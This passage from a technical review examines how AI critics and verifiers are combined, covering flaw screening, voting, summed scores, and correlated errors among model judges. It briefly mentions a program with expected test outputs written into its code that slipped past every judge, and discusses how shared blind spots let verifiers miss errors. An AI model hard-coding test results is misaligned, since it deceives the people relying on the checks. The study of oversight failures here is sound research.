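| Gemma 2 9B: third level | 92.8 | 51.1 | 2.7 |

When its two inputs agreed, Qwen almost always followed them, even if both were wrong. When they disagreed, it picked the right one only slightly more often than chance. Chaining such checks therefore can't raise accuracy much. As with best-of-2 selection, a checker that picks the right input from a mixed pair half the time leaves accuracy unchanged. If it picked the right one 70% of the time, an accuracy of 60% would rise to about 70% at the next level. This assumes that the inputs are independent and that the checker never recovers from two wrong ones, as Qwen almost never did.

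For these models, adding levels of critique mostly moved the problem to the next level. The models rarely worked out for themselves which side was right, so the last critique was only as good as the work below it. However, these were general models from 2024 and, unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, they had not been trained to check critiques. A checker weaker than the critics may also be good enough if the critics' claims are specific enough. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, the ranking of models stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the people who settle disputed critiques.

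### Requiring evidence for each reported flaw

A critic can make the second check easier by supplying evidence. Nie, Ye and colleagues designed OSVerify around this idea in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). They consider research problems for which AI can write many candidate proofs, but few are valid and experts have time to read only some. Discarding a valid proof could mean losing a discovery, so they limit the share of valid proofs the system may reject and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

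If a share *v* of the candidates is valid, and the system rejects a share *f* of the valid proofs and *t* of the invalid ones, the number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *t*) / (*v*(1 − *f*)).

Suppose 5% of candidate proofs are valid and the system rejects 5% of the valid ones. Experts then read about 13 proofs for each valid one if the system rejects 38% of the invalid proofs, and 7 if it rejects 70%.

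OSVerify's critic looks for flaws in the whole proof, then splits the proof into smaller parts and looks at each of them. For every flaw, it has to:

- quote the exact passage, unless the flaw concerns the proof as a whole;
- explain why the step fails;
- trace how the failure undermines the conclusion;
- leave out anything that a competent reader could easily repair.

A second model, the validator, reads the full proof and one reported flaw at a time. It classifies the flaw as not real, minor or substantial. If the critic offers a counterexample, the validator must check that the counterexample satisfies every assumption of the disputed claim. The validator judges each flaw 16 times, and the system rejects the proof if the validator rates any one flaw as substantial in enough of those judgments.

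Nie and colleagues compared this with having the same model judge the whole proof 16 times and taking a vote. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for a critic. The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs rejected when the system may reject at most 5% of valid ones.

| Model and proofs | Vote on the whole proof | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
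| gpt-oss-120b: Putnam | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b: Hard2Verify (competition level) | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b: First Proof (research level) | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5 mini: Putnam | 58.1 | 82.9 | – |
| GPT-5 mini: Hard2Verify | 82.9 | 85.7 | – |
| GPT-5 mini: First Proof | 42.6 | 60.0 | – |

These figures are somewhat optimistic for every method, because the team chose each rejection threshold on the same proofs it used for the evaluation. The sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs, so a 5% limit allows a method to reject at most two valid proofs in the first set and one in each of the others. In a fairer test, the team set the thresholds using 100 other valid Putnam proofs. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. The vote rejected nothing, because no threshold for it met the limit.

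The team also compared the two tasks on First Proof. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole proofs, it rated an invalid proof as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time. When it judged reported flaws, it rated a substantial flaw above a minor or nonexistent one 90% of the time. This supports the idea that checking a named flaw is easier than judging a whole proof. But the comparison isn't exact, because the two figures cover different items and another model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled which flaws were substantial.

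The team trained the validator on 1,687 reported flaws from proofs known to be valid or invalid. They labelled any flaw reported in a valid proof as no reason to reject it. For invalid proofs, a model with access to a reference solution first checked whether each reported flaw was substantial. Without this check, the validator would also learn from invented flaws in proofs that are wrong for other reasons. Leaving out the check lowered the share of invalid Putnam proofs rejected from 89.6% to 84.8%.

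On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator had already reached the limit set by the critic's recall, so training it did not improve the results. The extra checking also takes a lot of computation. On these proofs, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per proof, about half of them for validation. It still rejected more invalid proofs than the vote when both were allowed the same number of tokens.

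Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found nontrivial mistakes in every one, and experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions still held after corrections. Without a count of the reported flaws that experts dismissed, readers can infer little about precision from these results.

### Real flaws that the check removes

A second check can also throw out real flaws. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) measured this loss for static analysis, in which a tool searches code for vulnerabilities without running it. A second model marked findings it doubted, and an AI agent either contested the doubt or changed the search so that the finding disappeared. Of the 665 findings the agent removed over eight runs, 568 were false alarms and 97 were real vulnerabilities. The removals were therefore worthwhile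 only if missing a vulnerability is less than about six times as bad as dealing with a false alarm, and missing a serious security hole is probably far worse than that.

Developers can shift this balance by deciding what happens to a flaw that the checker can neither confirm nor refute. OSVerify treats it as not real, because the system is designed to protect valid proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) treats it as real. Its system rewrites a proof as separate components and has a critic examine each one. A second model then checks the reported flaws, but it may not overrule the critic's mathematics. It can dismiss a flaw only by quoting a passage from the original proof that correctly supplies what the critic found missing or misstated.

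This rule removes objections that arise only from the rewriting, but it keeps those based on the critic's own mathematical mistakes. When Nie and colleagues added OSVerify's validator, the method rejected 94.4% of invalid Hard2Verify proofs, up from 89.6%, with the same 5% limit on rejecting valid ones. One likely reason is that their validator can dismiss an objection for being mathematically wrong.

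## How are several critiques combined into one verdict?

Critiques that pass screening may still support different verdicts. For example, of five critics that read a proof, three may approve it, one may report a gap in the second step, and one may report an arithmetic error near the end. The system needs a rule for combining these reports into one verdict. The table lists the common rules.

| Rule | How it works | Main weakness |
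|---|---|---|
| Merge into a list | The system removes duplicates and gives the evaluator everything else | The evaluator still has to work out the verdict |
| Reject on any flaw | One critique, or one confirmed critique, is enough to reject the answer | One false critique can sink a sound answer |
| Majority vote | The answer fails if more than half of the critics object | The other critics can outvote the only one that noticed the flaw |
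| Add or average scores | Each critic scores the answer, and the total decides | A decisive objection can disappear in the total |
| Have a model read everything | Another model compares the critiques and writes the verdict | That model makes mistakes of its own |

Some systems use more than one rule. *AgentV-RL* (2026) has two verifiers for each solution. It averages their scores to rank solutions, but calls for a revision if either verifier objects. The stricter rule makes sense for revisions because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary one.

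### One example under different rules

Suppose five critics examine an answer independently. If the answer has a flaw, each critic catches it with probability 0.4. If the answer is sound, each critic reports a nonexistent flaw with probability 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that critics never report nonexistent flaws in a flawed answer.

If one critique is enough to reject an answer, a flawed answer is accepted only when all five critics miss the flaw, so the rule rejects 92% of flawed answers (1 − 0.6⁵). It also rejects 67% of sound answers (1 − 0.8⁵), because a sound answer is accepted only when all five critics approve it.

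A majority vote requires at least three objections. If each critic objects with probability *p*, the chance of this is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

This gives 0.32 for flawed answers (*p* = 0.4) and 0.06 for sound ones (*p* = 0.2). The vote nearly eliminates false alarms, but it catches fewer flaws than a single critic would. Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, and for each of these critics the more likely outcome is to miss the flaw. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula. Going from 2*m* + 1 to 2*m* + 3 voters changes the chance of a majority by

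C(2*m* + 1, *m*) × *p*<sup>*m*+1</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*m*+1</sup>(2*p* − 1),

where C(2*m* + 1, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* voters out of 2*m* + 1. Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative whenever *p* is below one half. In the example, recall falls from 0.40 with one critic to 0.35 with three and 0.32 with five.

If we add a filter that passes 90% of true critiques and 10% of false ones, each critic produces a surviving true critique with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and a surviving false one with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Rejecting an answer when any critique survives then catches 1 − 0.64⁵ = 0.89 of flawed answers and rejects 1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.10 of sound ones.

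The last two columns of the table show how far an evaluator could trust each verdict if half of all answers were flawed.

| Rule | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Rejected answers that are flawed | Accepted answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Any of five critics | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| At least two of five | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
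| Majority of five | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Filter, then any of five | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Changing the number of objections needed for a rejection only trades false rejections against false acceptances. The filter does better because it adds information about whether each specific claim is true.

It matters whether critiques are filtered before or after the vote, because a vote discards the claims and keeps only a count. In 60% of flawed answers, one or two critics identify the flaw but are outvoted, and a filter that runs after the vote can't recover their critiques. OSVerify and DeepSeekMath-V2's labeling rule both check the reported flaws before reaching a verdict.

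Screening slows the growth of false alarms but doesn't stop it. With 20 critics instead of five, the filtered rule would reject 33% of sound answers.

The example also shows why weak critics can help under one rule and do harm under another. *Odds Law* (2026) analyzes systems that accept an answer only if every independent verifier accepts it. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the same ratio, the chance of accepting a sound answer divided by the chance of accepting a flawed one. For the unfiltered critics this ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and five acceptances raise even odds to about 4.2 to 1. With the filter it is 0.98/0.64, or 1.53, and the odds reach 8.4 to 1. Requiring unanimous acceptance works whenever critics accept sound answers more often than flawed ones, but a vote also requires each critic to be right more than half of the time.

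All these figures assume that critics err independently, but real critics make many of the same mistakes. *HALLMARK* (2026) still found a similar trade-off in a simpler task, detecting faulty citations by looking them up in three databases. Flagging a citation when any database had no match caught 83.5% of the faulty ones but also flagged 72.9% of the good ones. Flagging it when fewer than half of the databases confirmed it caught 41.7% of the faulty ones and flagged 20.1% of the good ones. Requiring all three to have no match caught 25.1% and flagged 4.9%.

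### Systems that reject on any flaw

Strict rules are common in systems that write mathematical proofs, because one invalid step can ruin the whole argument. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad in which one model plays every role:

1. The model writes a solution and then tries to improve it.
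2. With new instructions, it checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in the justification.
3. In an optional step, it reviews the bug report and deletes issues that are not real.
4. It revises the solution and returns to step 2.
5. The system accepts a solution only if it passes five checks. It gives up on a solution if critical errors or major gaps persist.

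At the error rates in the example, two thirds of sound proofs would fail at least one of five checks. That would be unacceptable if failure were final, but here it leads to another revision. Repeated attempts also give a flawed proof more chances to pass. It has an 8% chance of passing all five checks in one round, and about a 55% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds if it isn't revised. Revision changes the proof, so the real risk depends on whether the revisions repair the flaw or only make it harder to see.

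The system solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the same models each wrote 32 solutions and chose the best one themselves, they scored between 21% and 38%. MathArena, which tests models on recent competitions, also ran the system on a contest for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%. These gains come from the whole process, including the revisions and repeated runs, so it is unknown how much the five checks contributed. Huang and Yang did not measure how often the checker was wrong. Their impression is that it seldom misses a critical error but sometimes objects to steps that mathematicians would consider trivial.

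*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) checked 300 olympiad proofs several times each. Additional checks kept improving the results when any reported error was enough to reject a proof, but barely changed them when the verdict was decided by majority vote.

The best version first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to seven checks. It stops after the first round in which it finds an error. With GPT-5 mini, this raised the share of flawed proofs rejected from about 68% (calculated from the other reported scores) to 84%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%.

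Some of that loss may not be real. The team reviewed a sample of proofs that the method had rejected but the benchmark's graders considered correct, and classified the errors each model had reported.

| Model | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

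The team was judging its own method, so outside reviewers might have sorted some cases differently, but the difference between the models is still large. Many of a strong critic's apparent false alarms are mistakes in the answer key, while nearly all of a weak critic's are real false alarms. With a strong critic, rejecting an answer for any reported flaw throws out few correct answers.

### Merging the objections

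When many critics review a long proof, several will often describe the same flaw in different words. *STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system for research problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The system merges these duplicates but keeps every distinct substantive objection. A single concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, and general statements that the proof looks correct can't cancel it. Each defect is also listed with the section where it arises, so the system can rewrite that section or, if the whole strategy has failed, look for a new strategy.

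The system merges 16 reviews in stages so that no model has to read them all at once. In each of the first eight merging steps, a model reads five reviews chosen at random and writes a combined review. Five further steps do the same with those eight results, and a final step combines the last five. The random groups overlap, and each original review appears in an average of 2.5 of the first eight groups.

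Even with overlap, the system can miss an objection. The chance that a particular review is not drawn in the first eight steps is (11/16)⁸, or about 5%. If only one reviewer found the fatal defect, the system could miss it this way. A simple safeguard would be to include every review in at least one group.

### Systems that vote

Colosseum uses a vote when it has to choose between two proofs. Lin and colleagues ran it on 300 theorems from TCS-Bench, a benchmark drawn from research papers, once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash. An automated grader with access to the original proofs accepted 54.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro proofs and 55.0% of the Gemini 3.7 Flash proofs. For each theorem, Gemini 3.7 Flash then wrote eight critiques of the Gemini 3.1 Pro proof. The system submitted that proof if Gemini 3.7 Flash judged it correct in at least five of the critiques, and the other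 proof if not. Accuracy rose to 71.0%.

At least one of the two proofs was correct for 77.3% of the theorems, the most that any choice between them could achieve. By these figures, exactly one proof was correct for 137 theorems, and the vote picked it for 118 of them, or 86%. A vote suits this decision because rejecting one proof means submitting the other, so both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But when a system must decide whether to trust a single proof, accepting a flawed one may be much worse than rejecting a sound one.

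Voting also works well only if the voters are good enough. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026), automatic checks voted on whether layouts of objects were acceptable. On 8 of 26 tasks, a simple majority vote was the best method tested. But it was the worst or second worst on four tasks where the average check accepted less than a third of the good layouts. Methods that gave more weight to the better checks handled such tasks better, but they needed labeled examples to learn the weights.

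Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, compared voting with a critique of the critique. They had Qwen3-32B check each step of about 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers, and used its judgments to train smaller critics. They combined the judgments in four ways:

- **Vote on each step.** The model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority decided whether each step was correct. The team kept one of the written checks that matched the majority on every step.
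- **Vote on the solution.** The majority of 16 checks decided only whether the whole solution was correct, and the team kept a check with that verdict.
- **Critique of the critique.** The model checked the solution once, criticized its own check, and wrote a revised one.
- **Hybrid.** The model criticized and revised a check chosen by a vote on the solution.

The next table shows how well the trained critics located the first error in a solution or recognized that there was none. The scores are F1, which here combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions.

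| Source of the training labels | Critic that only judges steps | Critic that also explains |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check with the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Vote on the solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Hybrid | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Critique of the critique alone produced the smallest gain in the study, 1.9 points for one of the two kinds of critic. It also used far less computation than 16 checks, so comparing the two directly is unfair. The hybrid is more informative because it adds a critique to the result of a vote. Adding it raised one score by 0.3 points and lowered the other by 1.3.

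Here the individual judgments were good enough for voting to help. On 788 steps that the team labeled by hand, a single check agreed with the label 76% of the time, and the step-level vote agreed 89% of the time. Voting on each step also avoids a false consensus. If three of five critics reject a solution but each faults a different step, a majority rejects the solution even though no step has a majority against it.

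Agreement can be a dangerous training target, however. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the most common answer among its own 16 solutions, training collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Additional votes improve the verdict less and less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) recommends starting with three to five votes when a model checks work against a list of criteria, and using more only if the improvement justifies the cost.

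### Systems that add up scores

DeepSeek-GRM, the critic that Liu and colleagues trained, gives each response a score from 1 to 10 in every critique. If critique *j* gives response *i* the score *S<sub>ij</sub>*, the final score after *k* critiques is

*S<sub>i</sub>*\* = *S<sub>i</sub>*<sub>1</sub> + *S<sub>i</sub>*<sub>2</sub> + … + *S<sub>ik</sub>*.

Adding up the scores from 32 critiques gives a total between 32 and 320, a finer scale than a single score. Before each critique, the critic writes the principles it will use to judge the responses, so different critiques can consider different qualities.

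The critic's average over four benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sampled critique to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Much of this gain only offsets the drop in score caused by random sampling, which the method needs to produce different critiques. A single critique written without randomness scored 69.9, so adding up 32 critiques improved on it by 1.1 points. Filtering out the low-rated half added 1.8 points more, so screening contributed more than pooling, as in the worked example.

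Adding up scores helps little if the scores hardly vary. Liu and colleagues also tested CLoud, a reward model that writes a critique and then gives a numerical score. Using eight samples improved its performance by only 0.3 points, because the scores stayed nearly the same even when the critiques changed a lot.

A total can also hide a serious flaw. Suppose five critics give one proof scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all give another proof a 7. The first proof wins by 37 to 35, even if its score of 1 came from the only critic that noticed a fatal error. Totals therefore suit responses with many small strengths and weaknesses better than work that a single error can invalidate.

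### A model that reads every critique

A model that reads all the critiques could in principle side with a minority that has the better argument. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) tested this on 350 pairs of responses in which one was objectively correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged each pair ten times, with instructions to explain the topic to a beginner first. It then read the question and all ten judgments, compared the judgments' strengths and weaknesses, and gave a final verdict.

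| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One judgment, plain instructions | 64.6% |
| One judgment, explaining the topic first | 74.0% |
| Majority of ten | 77.7% |
| Model that reads all ten | 78.6% |

Reading the judgments scored only 0.9 points higher than counting them, a difference of about three pairs. When Morandi repeated the experiment three times on 100 of the pairs, the averages were 78.0% and 77.4%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

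Morandi also reports that the two methods disagreed on 24 pairs, and that the reader was right on 18 of them and the vote on 6. That would be a net gain of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points, which doesn't fit the overall results. The reader gave no usable verdict on 1.4% of pairs, which counted as errors, but these are too few to explain the difference. The evidence that this reader finds the right answer when the majority is wrong is therefore weak.

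The reader also can't choose a correct judgment when all of them are wrong. About a quarter of its 75 remaining errors involved two programs that both looked correct, one of which had the expected test results written into its code. All ten judgments missed this, though running the programs might have exposed it.

Having a model read all the critiques is more practical than voting when they contain different suggestions or partial objections, because there may be no set of options to count.

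### An answer that stands until a critic refutes it

Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, the method in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, counts an answer as correct if no critic points out an error that a verifier with limited time confirms. The method is meant for fields where a person can confirm an error, such as a wrong step in a calculation, from a short excerpt without understanding the whole answer.

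The experiment used eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area and answered it. The other seven models tried to refute this answer or show that the question was unclear or contradictory, and a single upheld critique removed the question. The other models then answered each remaining question, and the model that wrote it could accept each answer or submit a critique claiming that the answer was wrong or too obscure to check.

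For each disputed answer, the critic and the answerer could each send up to five messages. The six models not involved in the dispute then judged the claim. If all six agreed, including on the type of outcome, their verdict stood. If not, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. A critique with several claims succeeded if at least one of them identified a material error.

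The models gave 1,819 answers to the valid questions. The question writers accepted 1,201 and disputed 618. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of these disputes, rejected 10, and passed 44 to people. (These published counts add up to 620, two more than the number of disputes.) People decided only about 7% of the disputes, so a false critique that convinced all six judges would count as a real error.

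When the team fitted the resulting ranking of the models to some of the questions and tested it on the rest, it correctly predicted whether an answer would stand 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its rank correlation with the models' results on three mathematics competitions was between 0.82 and 0.85. Four of the eight models were much stronger than the other four, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

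### Why surviving criticism does not prove correctness

If the verifier is reliable, one upheld error shows that an answer is wrong. The absence of upheld errors is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the critics may have missed a flaw. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* acknowledges that stronger critics or more time could still overturn such an answer.

In this experiment, most answers were checked less rigorously than the questions. Seven models tried to refute the answer that came with each question, but only the model that wrote the question criticized the other models' answers. A weak model could therefore let through an error that a stronger model in the group would have caught.

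Some wrong answers survived. The team had GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question. In 160 pairs, or 4.2%, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This test can't measure the full error rate, because two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

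The chance that an answer is sound if it survives criticism also depends on how often the generator is right. The best rule from the worked example rejects 89% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. If half of all answers are sound, 89% of the surviving answers are sound. If the generator's accuracy falls to 10% on harder problems, only 48% of the surviving answers are sound, even though the critics are as good as before. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the generator's accuracy as well as the critics' error rates to judge how far to trust a surviving answer.

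## When do extra critics add errors instead of removing them?

An extra critic makes a verdict more reliable if it catches flaws that the other critics miss. The calculations for combining critiques assumed that critics err independently, so each one caught something new. Real models often miss the same flaws, so an extra critic may add more false critiques than true ones.

### The jury theorem and effective votes

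The case for asking many judges goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury chooses between two options and has the same chance, above one half, of being right. If the members err independently, a majority vote is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. With nine members who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each member is right less than half of the time, a larger jury does worse.

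Members are independent if one member's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely. If all nine members had learned the same false facts from the same textbook, they would fail on the same questions, and their vote would be right only 70% of the time.

Most juries fall between these extremes, and the correlation φ between the members' errors measures how close they are to each. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two members with the same error rate are always wrong on the same questions. Two members who each get 30% of questions wrong will both be wrong on 9% of them if φ is 0, and on about 17% if φ is 0.391.

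The effect of φ on a panel follows from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent errors of variance σ² reduces the variance to σ²/*k*. If every pair of errors has correlation φ, the variance is σ²(φ + (1 − φ)/*k*), which never falls below σ²φ. Setting this equal to σ²/*n* gives the number of independent votes that would average out errors equally well:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

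Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. As the number of judges, *k*, grows, the number of effective votes, *n*, approaches 1/φ, so no number of such judges would be worth more than about 2.6 votes. The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote.

Correlated panels can also look more reliable than they are, because averaging can make their scores much steadier while removing little of their bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the formula to twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 but whose random errors are independent. Averaging their scores reduces the random error to 29% of a single evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

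### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these correlations in nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

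| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of the majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Predicted accuracy if the judges erred independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The prediction comes from a simulation that gave each judge its own error rates at three levels of difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item. It therefore accounts for everyone making more mistakes on hard items, but items that are hard only for models would still count as a shortfall.

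The comparison with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct labels to know which judge was best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the vote did improve on a judge picked at random.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 90.9% of these answers were correct. Nine independent judges of this quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

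Weighting the votes barely helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%, while a method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement lowered it to 70.7%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the shortfall. Weights chosen to offset the correlations did better on three of the four but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Removing a judge often worked better than reweighting. For example, accuracy on MNLI rose when Kohli removed any one of six judges.

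Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

### How common are shared mistakes?

*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller jury test on judging whether an event is plausible. The hardest cases were events meant to be somewhat implausible, such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. The team tested six models, five of them both with and without extended reasoning, and divided these 11 judges into a stronger and a weaker group. In both groups, the majority was right on fewer of the hard cases than the best judge, with 48% against 57%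 in the stronger group and 33% against 47% in the weaker one. On 5 of the 30 cases, all 11 judges were wrong.

This is weak evidence that correlation made the votes worse. There were only 30 cases, and many judges were right less than half the time, so the jury theorem predicts that voting would hurt even without correlation.

Larger studies show more clearly that models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

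Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. A critic may therefore be most likely to approve an error that it would have made itself.

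### When one critic is right and the majority is wrong

These studies count verdicts, but a critique also gives a reason that an evaluator can check. An evaluator who confirms one fatal flaw can reject a proof even if every other critic approved it. Correlated errors do less harm here because only one critic has to avoid the shared mistake and find the flaw.

A majority vote can reject correct answers that some of its members gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In Kohli's study, the vote was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items, while at least one judge was right on 94.9%.

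An evaluator that checked reasons could recover only part of this difference. Some of the lone correct answers were probably lucky, since guessing correctly is easy with two to four options, and a guess has no sound reason behind it for the evaluator to find. The evaluator may also share the majority's misconception, especially if it is another model.

### Flaws that no critic can see

Checking reasons is no help when every critic misses the flaw. Suppose a fifth of all flaws are invisible to every critic, and each critic has an independent 50% chance of catching any other flaw. Together, *k* critics have a recall of

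0.8 × (1 − 0.5<sup>*k*</sup>).

Five critics reach a combined recall of 0.78, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.80. The table compares them with critics that have the same individual recall but no shared blind spot. The last column assumes that one surviving critique is enough to reject an answer and that, after screening, each critic has an independent 2% chance of rejecting a sound answer.

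| Critics | Recall with a shared blind spot | Recall without one | Sound answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Going from five critics to ten raises recall by about 2 points but causes another 9% of sound answers to be rejected. If all the critics object to the same sound answers, ten critics reject no more of them than one does. Extra critics therefore do the most harm when they miss the same flaws and object to different sound answers.

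A low correlation doesn't rule out a shared blind spot. Each critic in the example misses 60% of flaws, and any two both miss 40%, compared with 36% if they were independent, so the correlation is only 0.17. By the formula for effective votes, five such critics are equivalent to three independent ones. That seems fairly good, but the formula doesn't show the limit at 0.80.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that a system that picks one of its members' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong, and that for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often that happens. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only about 2% of the problems.

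The task format also mattered. When 79 graduate-level science questions were presented as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the questions, according to a panel of five model judges. Writing a critique is more like writing an answer, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all critics miss a flaw.

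Comparing critics with each other can't reveal a blind spot they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging judges' scores doesn't remove an error common to all of them, and that the differences between their scores don't reveal it. Detecting the error takes outside information, such as test results or expert labels, or some extra structure in the task.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs of opposite claims to detect errors that models share, without needing to know the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they share at least one error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

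### What happens when auditors pool their findings

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested pooling on code. A Claude model wrote short Python functions, and Dong collected 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. An auditor model then read each function several times without seeing the hidden tests. A function counted as rejected if any reading reported a serious flaw.

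| Readings | Defective programs rejected | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Eight by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty by models from three families | 48.2% | 36.0% |

A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings by the same model caught about 30%, half of what eight independent readings would have caught at that rate, so the model largely kept finding and missing the same defects.

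Moving from eight readings to twenty caught another 18.2% of defective programs and rejected another 20.0% of correct ones. This is an improvement only if missing a defect is sufficiently worse than rejecting a correct program, and the threshold depends on how common defects are. If half of all programs are defective, missing a defect has to be at least 1.1 times as bad. If only a tenth are defective, it has to be about ten times as bad.

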